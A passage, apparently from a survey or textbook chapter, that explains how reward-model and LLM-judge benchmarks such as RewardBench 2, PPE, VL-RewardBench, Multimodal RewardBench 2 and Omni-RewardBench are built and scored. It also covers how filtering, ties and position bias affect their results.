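Outside the Ties domain, a judge has to rank the chosen response above three rejected ones, so guessing gives 25%. If a judge wins each of the three comparisons 90% of the time, independently, it gets the whole item right 73% of the time:

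0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

| Accuracy on each comparison | Accuracy with four responses, if comparisons are independent |
|---|---|
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 97% |

The four-response format widens the score gap between good judges. Judges with 90% and 95% accuracy on single comparisons score 13 points apart in this format instead of five.

In practice, the three comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same chosen response. If a judge gives that response an unusually low score, it may get all three comparisons wrong. A judge with 90% accuracy on each comparison could get all three right on anywhere from 70% of items, if it never makes two errors on the same item, to 90%, if its errors always occur together. A judge that ranks four responses at random puts the chosen one first 25% of the time, while three independent coin flips would all come out right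 12.5% of the time.

Malik and colleagues report that leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Much of this drop could come from the change in format alone, so it does not measure how much harder the new prompts are.

Generative judges need separate scoring rules. The researchers tried two methods, asking the judge to pick the best of all four responses and asking it to rate each response from 1 to 10. For each model, they reported the score from whichever method worked better. The models often gave several responses the same rating. A judge that gives its top rating to both the right response and one wrong response gets half a point, the average it would earn by breaking the tie at random.

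### How the Ties domain works

Some questions have several equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a judge should score all seven above any wrong answer without strongly preferring one of them. The Ties domain tests both requirements. The table gives invented scores from three judges for five answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
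| Red | Yes | 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | Yes | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Violet | Yes | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Brown | No | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Black | No | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Lowest correct minus highest incorrect** | | 3.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| **Highest correct minus lowest correct** | | 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The first check is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. Judges A and B pass, but Judge C fails because it scores brown above violet. The second check is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Judge A passes, with a gap of 3.5 and a spread of 0.5, but Judge B fails, with a gap of 1.0 and a spread of 6.0.

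Judges A and B would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test. But in RLHF, Judge B would give a chatbot six more points for changing its answer from violet to red, and only one more for changing it from brown to violet. So the chatbot would have a stronger incentive to always say "red" than to avoid wrong answers.

The domain score is a weighted average of the two checks, but the paper does not give the weights. The 25% baseline for guessing does not apply here. A judge that randomly ranked the five answers above would pass the first check one time in ten. With seven correct and seven incorrect answers, it would pass about once in 3,400 attempts.

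The overall RewardBench 2 score is the domain average, so each Ties item counts almost five times as much as each Focus item.

### Correct answers or human preferences

The labels in most of RewardBench 2 are meant to record which response is correct, while those in other benchmarks record which response people or AI models prefer. The preferred response can be wrong, because voters may not check facts. Correctness labels avoid this problem, but they can't cover matters of taste such as the necklace question.

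Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has both human preference labels and correctness labels. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, reports that the preference half has 16,038 pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users voted on. The responses come from 20 leading models, and the conversations are in more than 121 languages. The correctness half has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, for a total of 81,760 responses that can be checked with a program or answer key.

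The correctness half has 32 responses per prompt, so it can test Best-of-N directly. If eight of the 32 are correct, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time. A useful judge should do better than that, and its top choice should still be correct when many of the responses are wrong.

The correctness prompts come from five existing chatbot tests, including MATH and MMLU. Their answers are easy to check, but using them brings back the problem of reused prompts, which is why Malik and colleagues avoided these sources.

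One score based on the votes is accuracy, which is how often the judge agrees with individual votes. Another is the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking of the 20 models and the ranking from the votes. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, suggests that accuracy may matter more when a judge trains a model and correlation more when it ranks models. Random mistakes on individual pairs can cancel out in a ranking, but a consistent preference for one model's style does not, and could move that model several places.

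Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on both halves of PPE. The third judge in the table is one of a group they deliberately made bad by training on data with reversed labels.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | PPE, correctness | PPE, human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.6% | 64.6% | 63.2% |
| Based on Tulu 8B | 60.0% | 60.8% | 63.5% |
| Deliberately bad, based on Tulu 8B | 41.4% | 54.5% | 62.2% |

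The three judges are 31 points apart on RewardBench 2 but almost equal on human preference. Noisy votes probably explain part of this. The weakest of the three may also have learned what voters like, such as a pleasant style, without learning to recognise correct answers. But two even worse judges from the same group scored much lower on human preference, at 50.9% and 36.2%, so the human-preference half can still identify a very bad judge.

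RMB, another benchmark from 2024, also measures preference, but a language model supplied the labels. A high score therefore shows agreement with that model, and a judge trained on the model's labels has an advantage. The prompts come from the public part of WildChat, so they reflect real use but may appear in training data.

### Where RewardBench 2 scores stood in 2026

Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2 at the ICLR conference in 2026. The highest score in their table is 84.1%, from the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model by Liu and colleagues. The Wizwand site lists 86.5% for a variant trained on more data. It also lists 92.1% without naming the judge, so there is too little information to rely on that score.

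By August 2026, a Stanford site had recorded results from 188 judges on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues and described it as not yet saturated, meaning scores could still improve. The commercial models in the original table date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how the newest models would score.

In June 2026, a method with no training of the judge reached a similar level. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, wrote a page of guidance for each domain and added it to a generative judge's prompt. They produced the guidance in several steps:

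1. The judge evaluated 100 items from the domain without help.
2. A language model read the judge's answers and the correct labels, then drafted several procedures for judging such items.
3. The researchers tested the procedures on the same 100 items and kept the best ones.
4. The language model added more specific principles, and the researchers again kept whichever version scored highest.
5. They tested the final guidance on the remaining items in the domain.

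The table shows DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the held-out items. The simple guidance comes from a more basic version of the method.

| Domain | No guidance | Simple guidance | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.1% | 80.7% | 84.4% |
| Precise instruction following | 45.0% | 73.9% | 76.1% |
| Mathematics | 70.7% | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Safety | 68.0% | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| Focus | 88.6% | 91.0% | 92.3% |
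| **Average** | 68.3% | 84.9% | 86.8% |

This average leaves out Ties. The leading Skywork model in Malik and colleagues' table averages 84.7% on the same five domains, but that figure covers all the items. The two-point difference is too small to show which judge is better, especially since Yue and colleagues' test had only 60 items left on precise instructions.

The model did not change, so it already had much of the ability it needed. The guidance may have supplied the benchmark's conventions, such as always preferring the refusal on safety items. The 28-point gain on safety suggests that the original safety score partly measured whether the model had learned this rule.

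Yue and colleagues report that guidance written for one judge also helped others and that the method improved Best-of-N selection, so the guidance did more than exploit RewardBench 2. Generic advice about judging did not always help. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own criteria for each question, its average score fell from 57.0% to 50.6%.

Using 100 items per domain in this way is legitimate because the researchers disclosed it and tested on other items. But it makes comparisons harder, since a judge with labelled examples from a benchmark has an advantage over one without them.

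No one has documented an overlap with RewardBench 2 like the one Lambert found in the original benchmark. But its items have been public since 2025, so its use of previously unreleased prompts no longer protects it. The check against 20 chatbot tests also can't detect copies of its items in a reward model's training data.

*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* questions Skywork-Reward-V2's gains on seven benchmarks because Skywork has not released the training data. The post argues that the Magpie episode showed Skywork knew how to select existing data to score well on a popular benchmark. That is a reason for caution, but not evidence that Skywork trained the new model on test items. RewardBench 2 came out only about a month before the model, which left little time to train on it.

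Selecting data by benchmark score is harder to rule out. Liu and colleagues compared data-filtering methods by the average benchmark score of the judges each method produced. This is normal in model development, but each choice fits the process a little more closely to the benchmarks. Searching the training data for copied prompts would not detect that fitting. Test items that the developers have never seen would be a better check, whether or not the developers release their data.

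## How multimodal benchmarks test judges

Some multimodal benchmarks test whether a judge can check written answers against an image, and others test whether it can check generated images against a prompt. Both kinds need pairs of answers or images that are hard for current judges to compare but clear to people. Researchers find these pairs by filtering large pools of candidates, and the choice of filter strongly affects the scores.

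### VL-RewardBench

In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected 1,250 pairs of written answers to prompts with a single image. They criticise earlier tests, including MJ-Bench (which covers generated images), for relying on labels from AI models, which can favour AI-written text or a particular style.

| Group | Pairs | Sources | Typical difference between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
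| General requests | 183 | VLFeedback, WildVision | One is more accurate or more useful |
| Hallucination | 749 | POVID, RLAIF-V, RLHF-V | One misdescribes the image |
| Reasoning | 318 | MMMU-Pro, MathVerse | One has the wrong result or weaker reasoning |

The general and hallucination pairs come from existing preference datasets. The researchers selected them in three steps:

1. Four small vision-language models judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order.
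2. The researchers kept only the pairs on which all four models disagreed with the label in most of their attempts. This left 3,785 pairs.
3. Annotators removed pairs with wrong labels, answers that differed only in style, poor images or very specialised questions. This left 932 pairs.

The annotators removed three-quarters of the pairs the models had selected, probably in part because a filter for hard pairs also picks up labelling errors. Suppose 5% of 10,000 pairs are mislabelled. If all four models disagree with 5% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones, the filter keeps 475 correctly labelled pairs and 400 mislabelled ones. Almost half of the selected labels would be wrong, so the human check matters much more than it would for a random sample.

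The reasoning pairs did not go through this filter. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the questions, and the researchers paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o then proposed a label for each pair, and people checked it. After this check, 318 of the 1,204 pairs remained.

The table shows pairwise accuracy. The last column is the domain average, which Li and colleagues recommend because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark.

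| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Domain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 38.1% | 32.8% | 58.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% | 33.9% |

Qwen2-VL 7B does far worse than guessing on hallucination pairs because it was one of the four models used to filter them, and the researchers chose pairs that it gets wrong. Other judges with similar tendencies also score below 50%. When Li and colleagues sampled pairs at random from the same sources, the Gemini models scored above 95%. A score of 62% on VL-RewardBench therefore doesn't mean a judge gets 38% of ordinary comparisons wrong.

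GPT-4o's lead on reasoning also calls for some caution, because the model drafted the labels and wrote some of the answers. People checked every label, but they may have accepted GPT-4o's choice in close cases.

Judges trained on RLAIF-V, RLHF-V, POVID or VLFeedback may have an advantage too. Developers who train on those datasets need to remove the benchmark's pairs first.

### Do judges fail more at perception than at reasoning?

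Li and colleagues concluded that judges struggle more with basic perception than with reasoning. They labelled the type of mistake in 895 pairs. In 59% of these, an answer was wrong about whether an object was present, and in 21% it misidentified something, such as text or a position. Judges typically got more than 67% of these two kinds of pair wrong, compared with an average of 41.8% of reasoning pairs.

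However, the researchers selected the perception pairs because small models failed on them, and did not select the reasoning pairs this way. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%, so the 67% error rate on perception shows that judges chose the wrong answer more often than chance, as one would expect from this selection. The 41.8% error rate on reasoning is also poor, only about eight points better than guessing.

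The strongest judges don't show a consistent gap between hallucination and reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher on hallucination, 72.5% to 64.2%, while GPT-4o scored only slightly lower on hallucination than on reasoning. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that many judges in 2024 made the same perceptual mistakes.

The selection also complicates comparisons between model sizes, because the filter picked out pairs that the smaller Qwen model got wrong. Qwen2-VL's error rate on counting fell from 74.1% at 7 billion parameters to 55.9% at 72 billion, while reasoning errors fell by an average of only six points with scale. A different model with the same ability as the smaller one would also have done better on those pairs, because it makes different mistakes.

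Asking a judge several times and taking a majority vote helped some judges and hurt others. GPT-4o's average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, while Qwen2-VL 72B lost 1.7 points with five votes. Voting reduces random mistakes but reinforces systematic ones. If a judge has a 60% chance of being right each time, a majority of five independent votes is right 68% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

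Training a model specifically to judge helped more. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model gained 14.7 points when trained to score answers one at a time and 9.2 points when trained to compare two answers. The single-answer version was better at detecting hallucinations, but the comparing version reached 60.0% on reasoning.

### Multimodal RewardBench

In 2025, Yasunaga and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks and filtered less aggressively. Their benchmark has 5,211 items in six areas. The table omits safety and lists mathematics and code, the two parts of reasoning, on separate rows.

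| Area | Items | Where the two answers come from | Best score | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | Two different models | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| General preference | 654 | Two different models | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Knowledge | 630 | The same model | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| Mathematics | 514 | The same model | 68.9% | 50.6% |
| Code | 582 | Mostly existing datasets | 65.1% | 51.7% |
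| Short visual questions | 1,200 | A dataset's answer and a generated wrong one | 87.2% | 55.8% |

For knowledge and mathematics, the researchers sampled ten answers from one model and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. Because both answers come from the same model, a judge cannot succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model. The researchers dropped the 20% of prompts on which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong.

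Experts then checked the reasoning in the answers that reached the correct result and found flaws in 40% of them. The researchers removed those items.

Other areas give a judge more stylistic clues to the chosen answer. In the 300 items that ask for LaTeX code to reproduce a screenshot, the chosen answer is the original code and the rejected one is a model's attempt. A judge might pick the original by recognising that a person wrote it, without comparing either version with the screenshot.

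The general correctness and general preference groups use the same kinds of prompt, such as requests for a long caption. Three annotators said whether each answer in a pair was correct and which was better. Pairs with only one correct answer went into the correctness group, and pairs whose answers were both correct or both incorrect went into the preference group.

The small Llama model came within about three points of the best judge on preference but was 31 points behind on short visual questions. This may be because people often prefer clearer or more detailed answers, and a judge can recognise those qualities without understanding the image well. Correctness was harder even for the best judge, which had to find a factual or visual error in a long answer.

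Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro shared the top overall score of 72.0%. This score is an average over all items, so the short visual questions make up almost a quarter of it. Without them, Claude's score would be 67.9%.

### How clearer instructions raised agreement

In pilot studies, Yasunaga and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about small or ambiguous details, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, so the team revised the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. A caption that says only "this is a photo of a person" is accurate but counts as inadequate because it leaves out too much.

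After the changes, all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%. Three people flipping coins would agree 25% of the time. If each annotator is right with probability p and they make independent errors, the chance that all three agree is:

p³ + (1 − p)³

| Unanimous agreement | Implied accuracy of one annotator | Implied accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
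| 61% | 85% | 94% |
| 75% | 91% | 98% |

Under these assumptions, the new instructions reduced the share of wrong labels from about 6% to 2%, partly because the question was easier. A judge gets no credit on this benchmark for noticing minor errors, and may lose points if it prefers an answer with fewer of them to the one that annotators chose.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2, step by step

Neither of these benchmarks tests judges on generated images. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, did so with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks:

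- **Text-to-image.** The judge compares two images generated from the same prompt.
- **Image editing.** The judge compares two edited versions of one to three input images.
- **Interleaved generation.** The judge compares two sequences of text and images, such as illustrated stories or instructions.
- **Multimodal reasoning.** The judge compares two solutions to a visual problem. Some solutions include sketches or other images that the model made while working on the problem.

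The answers come from 23 models and agents, many of them from 2025. For the first three tasks, the researchers chose pairs as follows:

1. They took prompts from the test portions of existing benchmarks and added new tasks, such as editing an image to include a lot of text.
2. Nine AI judges compared each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, for a total of 18 verdicts. If at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, which means 17 or 18 of them, the researchers dropped the pair as too easy.
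3. Three paid annotators rated each answer for qualities such as faithfulness to the prompt and technical quality. They then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale, where 1 and 2 favoured one answer, 5 to 7 favoured the other, and 3 and 4 counted as a tie.
4. The researchers dropped pairs whose highest and lowest ratings were more than four points apart, whose average rating was between 3 and 4, or whose majority verdict was a tie.

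Annotators rated about 5,900 pairs, of which roughly half were kept. In one kept pair, the same Gemini model generated both images, and the losing image did not match the prompt because it showed only five people.

The reasoning task has known answers, so the researchers used a different procedure. Three annotators checked each solution independently. A chosen solution needed the right answer and reasoning that all three accepted. In 676 pairs the rejected solution has the wrong answer, and in the other 324 it has the right answer but reasoning that all three found seriously flawed.

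### What the filters do to the scores

The AI filter makes the benchmark harder by removing obvious cases. Suppose a judge is always right on 500 easy pairs and right on 70% of 500 harder ones. Its accuracy on all 1,000 pairs is 85%. Once the easy pairs are removed, the same judge scores 70%. Hu and colleagues do not report how many pairs the AI judges removed, so readers can't convert scores on the benchmark into accuracy on ordinary pairs.

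The filter can also remove some of the hardest pairs. It ran before people had labelled anything, so it measured whether the AI judges agreed with each other, not whether they were right. If all nine preferred a beautiful image with the wrong number of apples, the filter would have discarded that pair as easy. VL-RewardBench instead keeps the pairs that its small models all get wrong. A mistake that nearly every judge makes can therefore dominate VL-RewardBench but be missing from the image generation tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2.

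Hu and colleagues consider this risk small because they used a varied group of judges and a high threshold. However, eight of the nine judges came from OpenAI or Google, and three of those were sizes of Gemma 3, so the nine may share more mistakes than unrelated models would.

As in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, removing contested pairs raises the reported agreement between people. Excluding ties, annotators agreed with each other 95.6% of the time on the pairs that survived. But the rules remove nearly every pair on which the annotators clearly took opposite sides. When two annotators favour one answer and the third favours the other, only four combinations of ratings pass:

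| Ratings | Highest minus lowest | Average | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5 | 4 | 2.3 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 5 | 4 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 2, 5, 6 | 4 | 4.3 | Yes |
| 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 4.7 | Yes |
| 2, 5, 5 | 3 | 4.0 | No, the average is too close to the middle |
| 2, 6, 7 | 5 | 5.0 | No, the ratings are too far apart |

The company that supplied the annotators also flagged disagreements and had people correct judgments where necessary, so the final ratings weren't fully independent.

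Hu and colleagues contrast their judges' scores with human agreement of more than 90%. Both filters widen that gap, because one removes pairs on which AI judges agree and the other pairs on which people disagree. On a random sample of pairs, the judges would probably score higher and people would agree less often.

Contested pairs may have no right answer, which is still a good reason to remove them. Agreement on the remaining labels is also high, so labelling errors can explain only a small part of the judges' mistakes.

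### Results on Multimodal RewardBench 2

Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and both verdicts counted. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore scores 50%.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
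| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.4% | 57.1% | 48.4% | 47.5% | 50.9% |

With 1,000 pairs per task, chance can move a score by almost three points in either direction, so it could explain Gemini 3 Pro's one-point lead over GPT-5 on editing. Gemini 3 Pro's nine-point lead on reasoning is much more convincing. The nine judges in the filter included GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, which could have put GPT-5 at a slight disadvantage on the first three tasks. The filter did not apply to reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro's lead is largest.

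Many existing benchmarks use GPT-4o to grade other models, but it does barely better than guessing on the reasoning pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is no longer suitable for evaluating the best multimodal models.

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is the newest judge in the comparison, so these results are a poor guide to models released in 2026.

Some edits were much easier to judge than others. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 84.6% of pairs in which the edit added a lot of text, but only 68.5% of pairs in which it combined several images. Missing or misspelled words are easy to spot, whereas judging a combined image requires checking that each person or object still looks like the original and fits into the new scene.

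Judges also did better when the two answers came from different models:

| Judge | Text-to-image, same model | Text-to-image, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 59.1% | 71.0% |

Two images from one model tend to be similar in quality, so the judge has to notice smaller differences. In Best-of-N and RLHF, a judge usually compares answers from a single model, so the column with the lower scores is more relevant there.

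As with VL-RewardBench, repeated voting helped little. Using nine votes raised the scores of the GPT and Gemini judges tested by about one point and did not help the Qwen3-VL judges.

### Why older reward models fail on newer images

Hu and colleagues also tested reward models built specifically for images. All the models in the table except CLIPScore and VQAScore had learned from human preferences.

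| Judge of text-to-image pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |

ImageReward, from 2023, scores only four points above guessing. One likely reason is that several of these reward models were trained on images from much older generators, such as Stable Diffusion 2.1. They may have learned mainly to spot obvious faults such as distorted faces, much as text judges trained on weak models' responses can learn to reward coherence. Two images from a 2025 generator may both look polished and differ only in a detail, such as the position of an object or the spelling of a sign.

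Hu and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation, and their results don't rule out others. The older reward models also started from smaller networks, which may not interpret complex prompts correctly. The AI filter would have removed many pairs with obvious faults, the ones these models were most likely to judge correctly. Testing the same reward models on old and new images generated from the same prompts would help distinguish between these explanations.

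Training on preferences still helps. HPSv3 and UnifiedReward both started from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which scores 50.4% on these pairs without it, and each gained more than nine points. EditReward started from the same model and reached 67.2% on edits of a single image, slightly above the much larger Qwen3-VL 32B at 66.4%. On text-to-image pairs, however, a recent general-purpose model with suitable instructions outperformed all the specialised ones.

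### Checklists for generated images

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranks image generators using a checklist that turns each prompt into yes/no questions. A judge answers the questions for each image, which shows which parts of the prompt the image followed. Choosing the better of two images doesn't provide that detail. The benchmark tests the generators rather than the judge, so it complements the tests of judges described above.

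The benchmark has 310 prompts that people submitted to Arena between January and March 2026. The researchers chose long, complicated prompts, averaging about 430 words. They used Gemini 3 Pro to split each prompt into about 30 questions and record which questions depend on others. For example, asking whether a plate is white makes sense only if there is a plate.

Suppose the prompt asks for two red apples on a white plate, and the image shows two red apples on a white tablecloth. The judge might look at the tablecloth and say that the plate is white. The dependency rule prevents this error by setting the answer to "no" for every question that depends on a missing object.

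| Question | Depends on | Simple checklist | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there apples? | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Are there exactly two? | Apples | Yes | Yes |
| Are they red? | Apples | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a plate? | Nothing | No | No |
| Is the plate white? | Plate | Yes, by mistake | No |
| Are the apples on the plate? | Apples and plate | No | No |
| **Score** | | 4/6 = 67% | 3/6 = 50% |

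The final score is the share of questions answered "yes". A missing object can therefore lower the score by several points, but a wrong colour by only one. An object's weight in the score depends on how many questions Gemini 3 Pro wrote about it, and may not match its importance to the user.

The best of the 11 generators, a Gemini 3 Pro image model, scored 85.5% for faithfulness, and the lowest scored 52.3%. On DPG-Bench, an older test with simpler prompts, the same generators all scored between 89% and 97%. The faithfulness ranking also differed from Arena's public ranking, which is based on users' votes. Recraft V4 ranked 29th in Arena but fourth of 11 on faithfulness, and Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked 15th in Arena but tenth on faithfulness. Ban and colleagues take this as a sign that voters sometimes care more about beauty than about details of the prompt.

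To check the judges, a human annotator answered 1,810 questions about 100 images. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer 93.0% of the time, and Qwen3.5 27B 91.9%. These figures aren't comparable with scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2, because answering a question about one detail is much easier than choosing between two good images. Even at 93% accuracy, a judge would get about two of the 30 questions about each image wrong, which could reverse the order of two similar images. The errors matter less when averaged over 310 prompts, unless they consistently favour one generator.

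Such favouritism is possible because Gemini 3 Flash judged the ranking that a Gemini image model won. When Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the questions instead, every score fell by five to nine points, but no generator moved more than one place. Gemini 3 Flash still answered the questions, so this tests the effect of changing the questions, not the judge.

The researchers also used checklists to train image generators. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3's scores alone raised those scores by 33% but reduced faithfulness by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone improved faithfulness by 8% but did not improve HPSv3 or PickScore scores. The researchers got the best results by putting the checklist and PickScore rewards on the same scale and combining them. People preferred images from the combined method to those from six alternatives in 64.1% of 1,899 comparisons.

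The dependency rule contributed to this result. Without it, the generator won only 45.8% of comparisons with the full version. Gemini 3 Flash judged these comparisons, so this figure may partly reflect that model's preferences.

### Video, audio and 3D

*Omni-Reward*, which appeared at the ICLR conference, extends testing to other media with Omni-RewardBench. This benchmark has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks and includes a written criterion with each pair. A different benchmark presented at the ACL conference in 2026 has the same name, so scores labelled "Omni-RewardBench" may come from either.

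| Medium | Judging text about it | Judging generated or edited versions |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Not applicable | Yes |
| Images | Yes | Yes, both generation and editing |
| Video | Yes | Yes |
| Audio | Yes | Yes |
| 3D objects | No | Yes |

As in the training data from the same project, the response that should win depends on the criterion. Of two clips of a dog running along a beach, one might win on natural motion and the other on consistent markings.

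Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. The researchers discarded 23% of the examples because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because the labels conflicted. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they kept ties. The benchmark has one score that includes ties and another that leaves them out. With ties, a judge has three possible answers, so random guessing scores 33% instead of 50%.

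The video questions use clips of 30 seconds to about six minutes, with answers from four models. The generated audio clips all come from one model, and so do the 3D objects. This removes style differences between models, but the results may not apply to other generators. Judges see each 3D object as a set of images from different angles, so this task mainly tests whether they can combine several views.

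With ties included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.5% and the open model Gemma 3 27B scored 65.1%. The judge the researchers trained scored 65.4%, or 73.7% without ties. Existing judges were particularly weak on generated audio, 3D objects and edited images.

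## Judgment quality: order, style and reasoning

A judge may prefer the better answer because it detected an error in the other one, or because the better answer came first, was longer or had neater headings. Pairwise accuracy counts the verdict as correct in each case. To tell these cases apart, researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and see whether the verdict changes. With generative judges, they can also compare the judge's written reasons with those that people gave.

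### Scoring a judge in both orders

A generative judge that compares two answers reads one before the other, so the order can affect its verdict. The usual test for this is to show the judge every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. A scalar reward model scores each response on its own, so order can't affect its scores.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses and sees each pair in both orders. It is right both times on 60 pairs, wrong both times on 20, and changes its verdict on the other 20. Each change produces one right verdict and one wrong one, so the judge's average accuracy is 60% plus half of 20%, or 70%. If a pair counts only when both verdicts are right, the judge scores 60%. If the benchmark leaves out pairs with conflicting verdicts, the judge scores 75%, because it is right on 60 of the remaining 80.

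| Judge | Average of both orders | Right in both orders | Conflicting pairs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% | No pairs left |

Hu and colleagues average the verdicts from the two response orders in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) use a stricter rule in *JudgeBench*, a text benchmark. They accept a tie in one order if the verdict in the other is right, but count two ties or a reversed verdict as wrong.

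The average is the better estimate of accuracy for a developer who runs the judge once per pair, with the two responses in random order. A developer who runs it once in each order and discards conflicting verdicts would keep 80% of the pairs here, and 75% of the verdicts on those pairs would be correct.

### Position bias in recent judges

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. Bias here is the gap between 50% and the share of verdicts for one position. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Models from the same developer also differed widely, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 12.5 points. The researchers had predicted that three newer reasoning models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, would all stay below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8.

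These figures can understate the problem because they measure only the net preference. If a judge picks whichever response comes first on 10% of pairs and whichever comes second on another 10%, its net bias is zero even though a fifth of its verdicts depend on order. The figures do show the minimum share of verdicts that changed with order. A judge that prefers the same response in both orders picks each position once, so only changed verdicts can create an imbalance. Ignoring ties, a bias of 19.2 points means that Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on at least 38% of pairs.

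Other tests directly count how often verdicts change when the answers are swapped. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot answers that contain advertising. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent after a swap, and the most stable judge was inconsistent in 24.4%. These judges could also declare a tie, which gave them more ways to be inconsistent. The rate can be much higher with long answers. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older model, picked the same position in both orders on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset. Random choices would do so half the time.

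Some judges prefer the second answer, although Hu and colleagues describe position bias as a preference for the first. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined cases where order affected the verdict on SummEval, a dataset of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of 908 such cases, and the first in both orders in one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second, as did DeepSeek V4 Flash, though much less strongly. These counts cover only the affected cases, so they show the direction of the bias but not how often it occurs.

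A judge can find the flaw in an option and still choose that option when the order changes, so a changed verdict doesn't always mean the judge was guessing. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between a machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. When a judge chose the sound design in only one order, another model checked whether the judge's explanation named the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had named it in 92.0% of these cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%.

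Even when they chose correctly in both orders, several judges were less confident and reasoned for longer when the sound design came second.

Asking the judge in both orders exposes the bias but doubles the number of queries. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) explores a check that runs the judge in only one order and uses its internal activations to predict whether a swap would change the verdict. Removing the bias is harder than detecting it. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested corrections for it on a related task, sorting items into ordered categories, and none eliminated it.

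### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges prefer a correct answer to a wrong one when the wrong one looks better. In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66.

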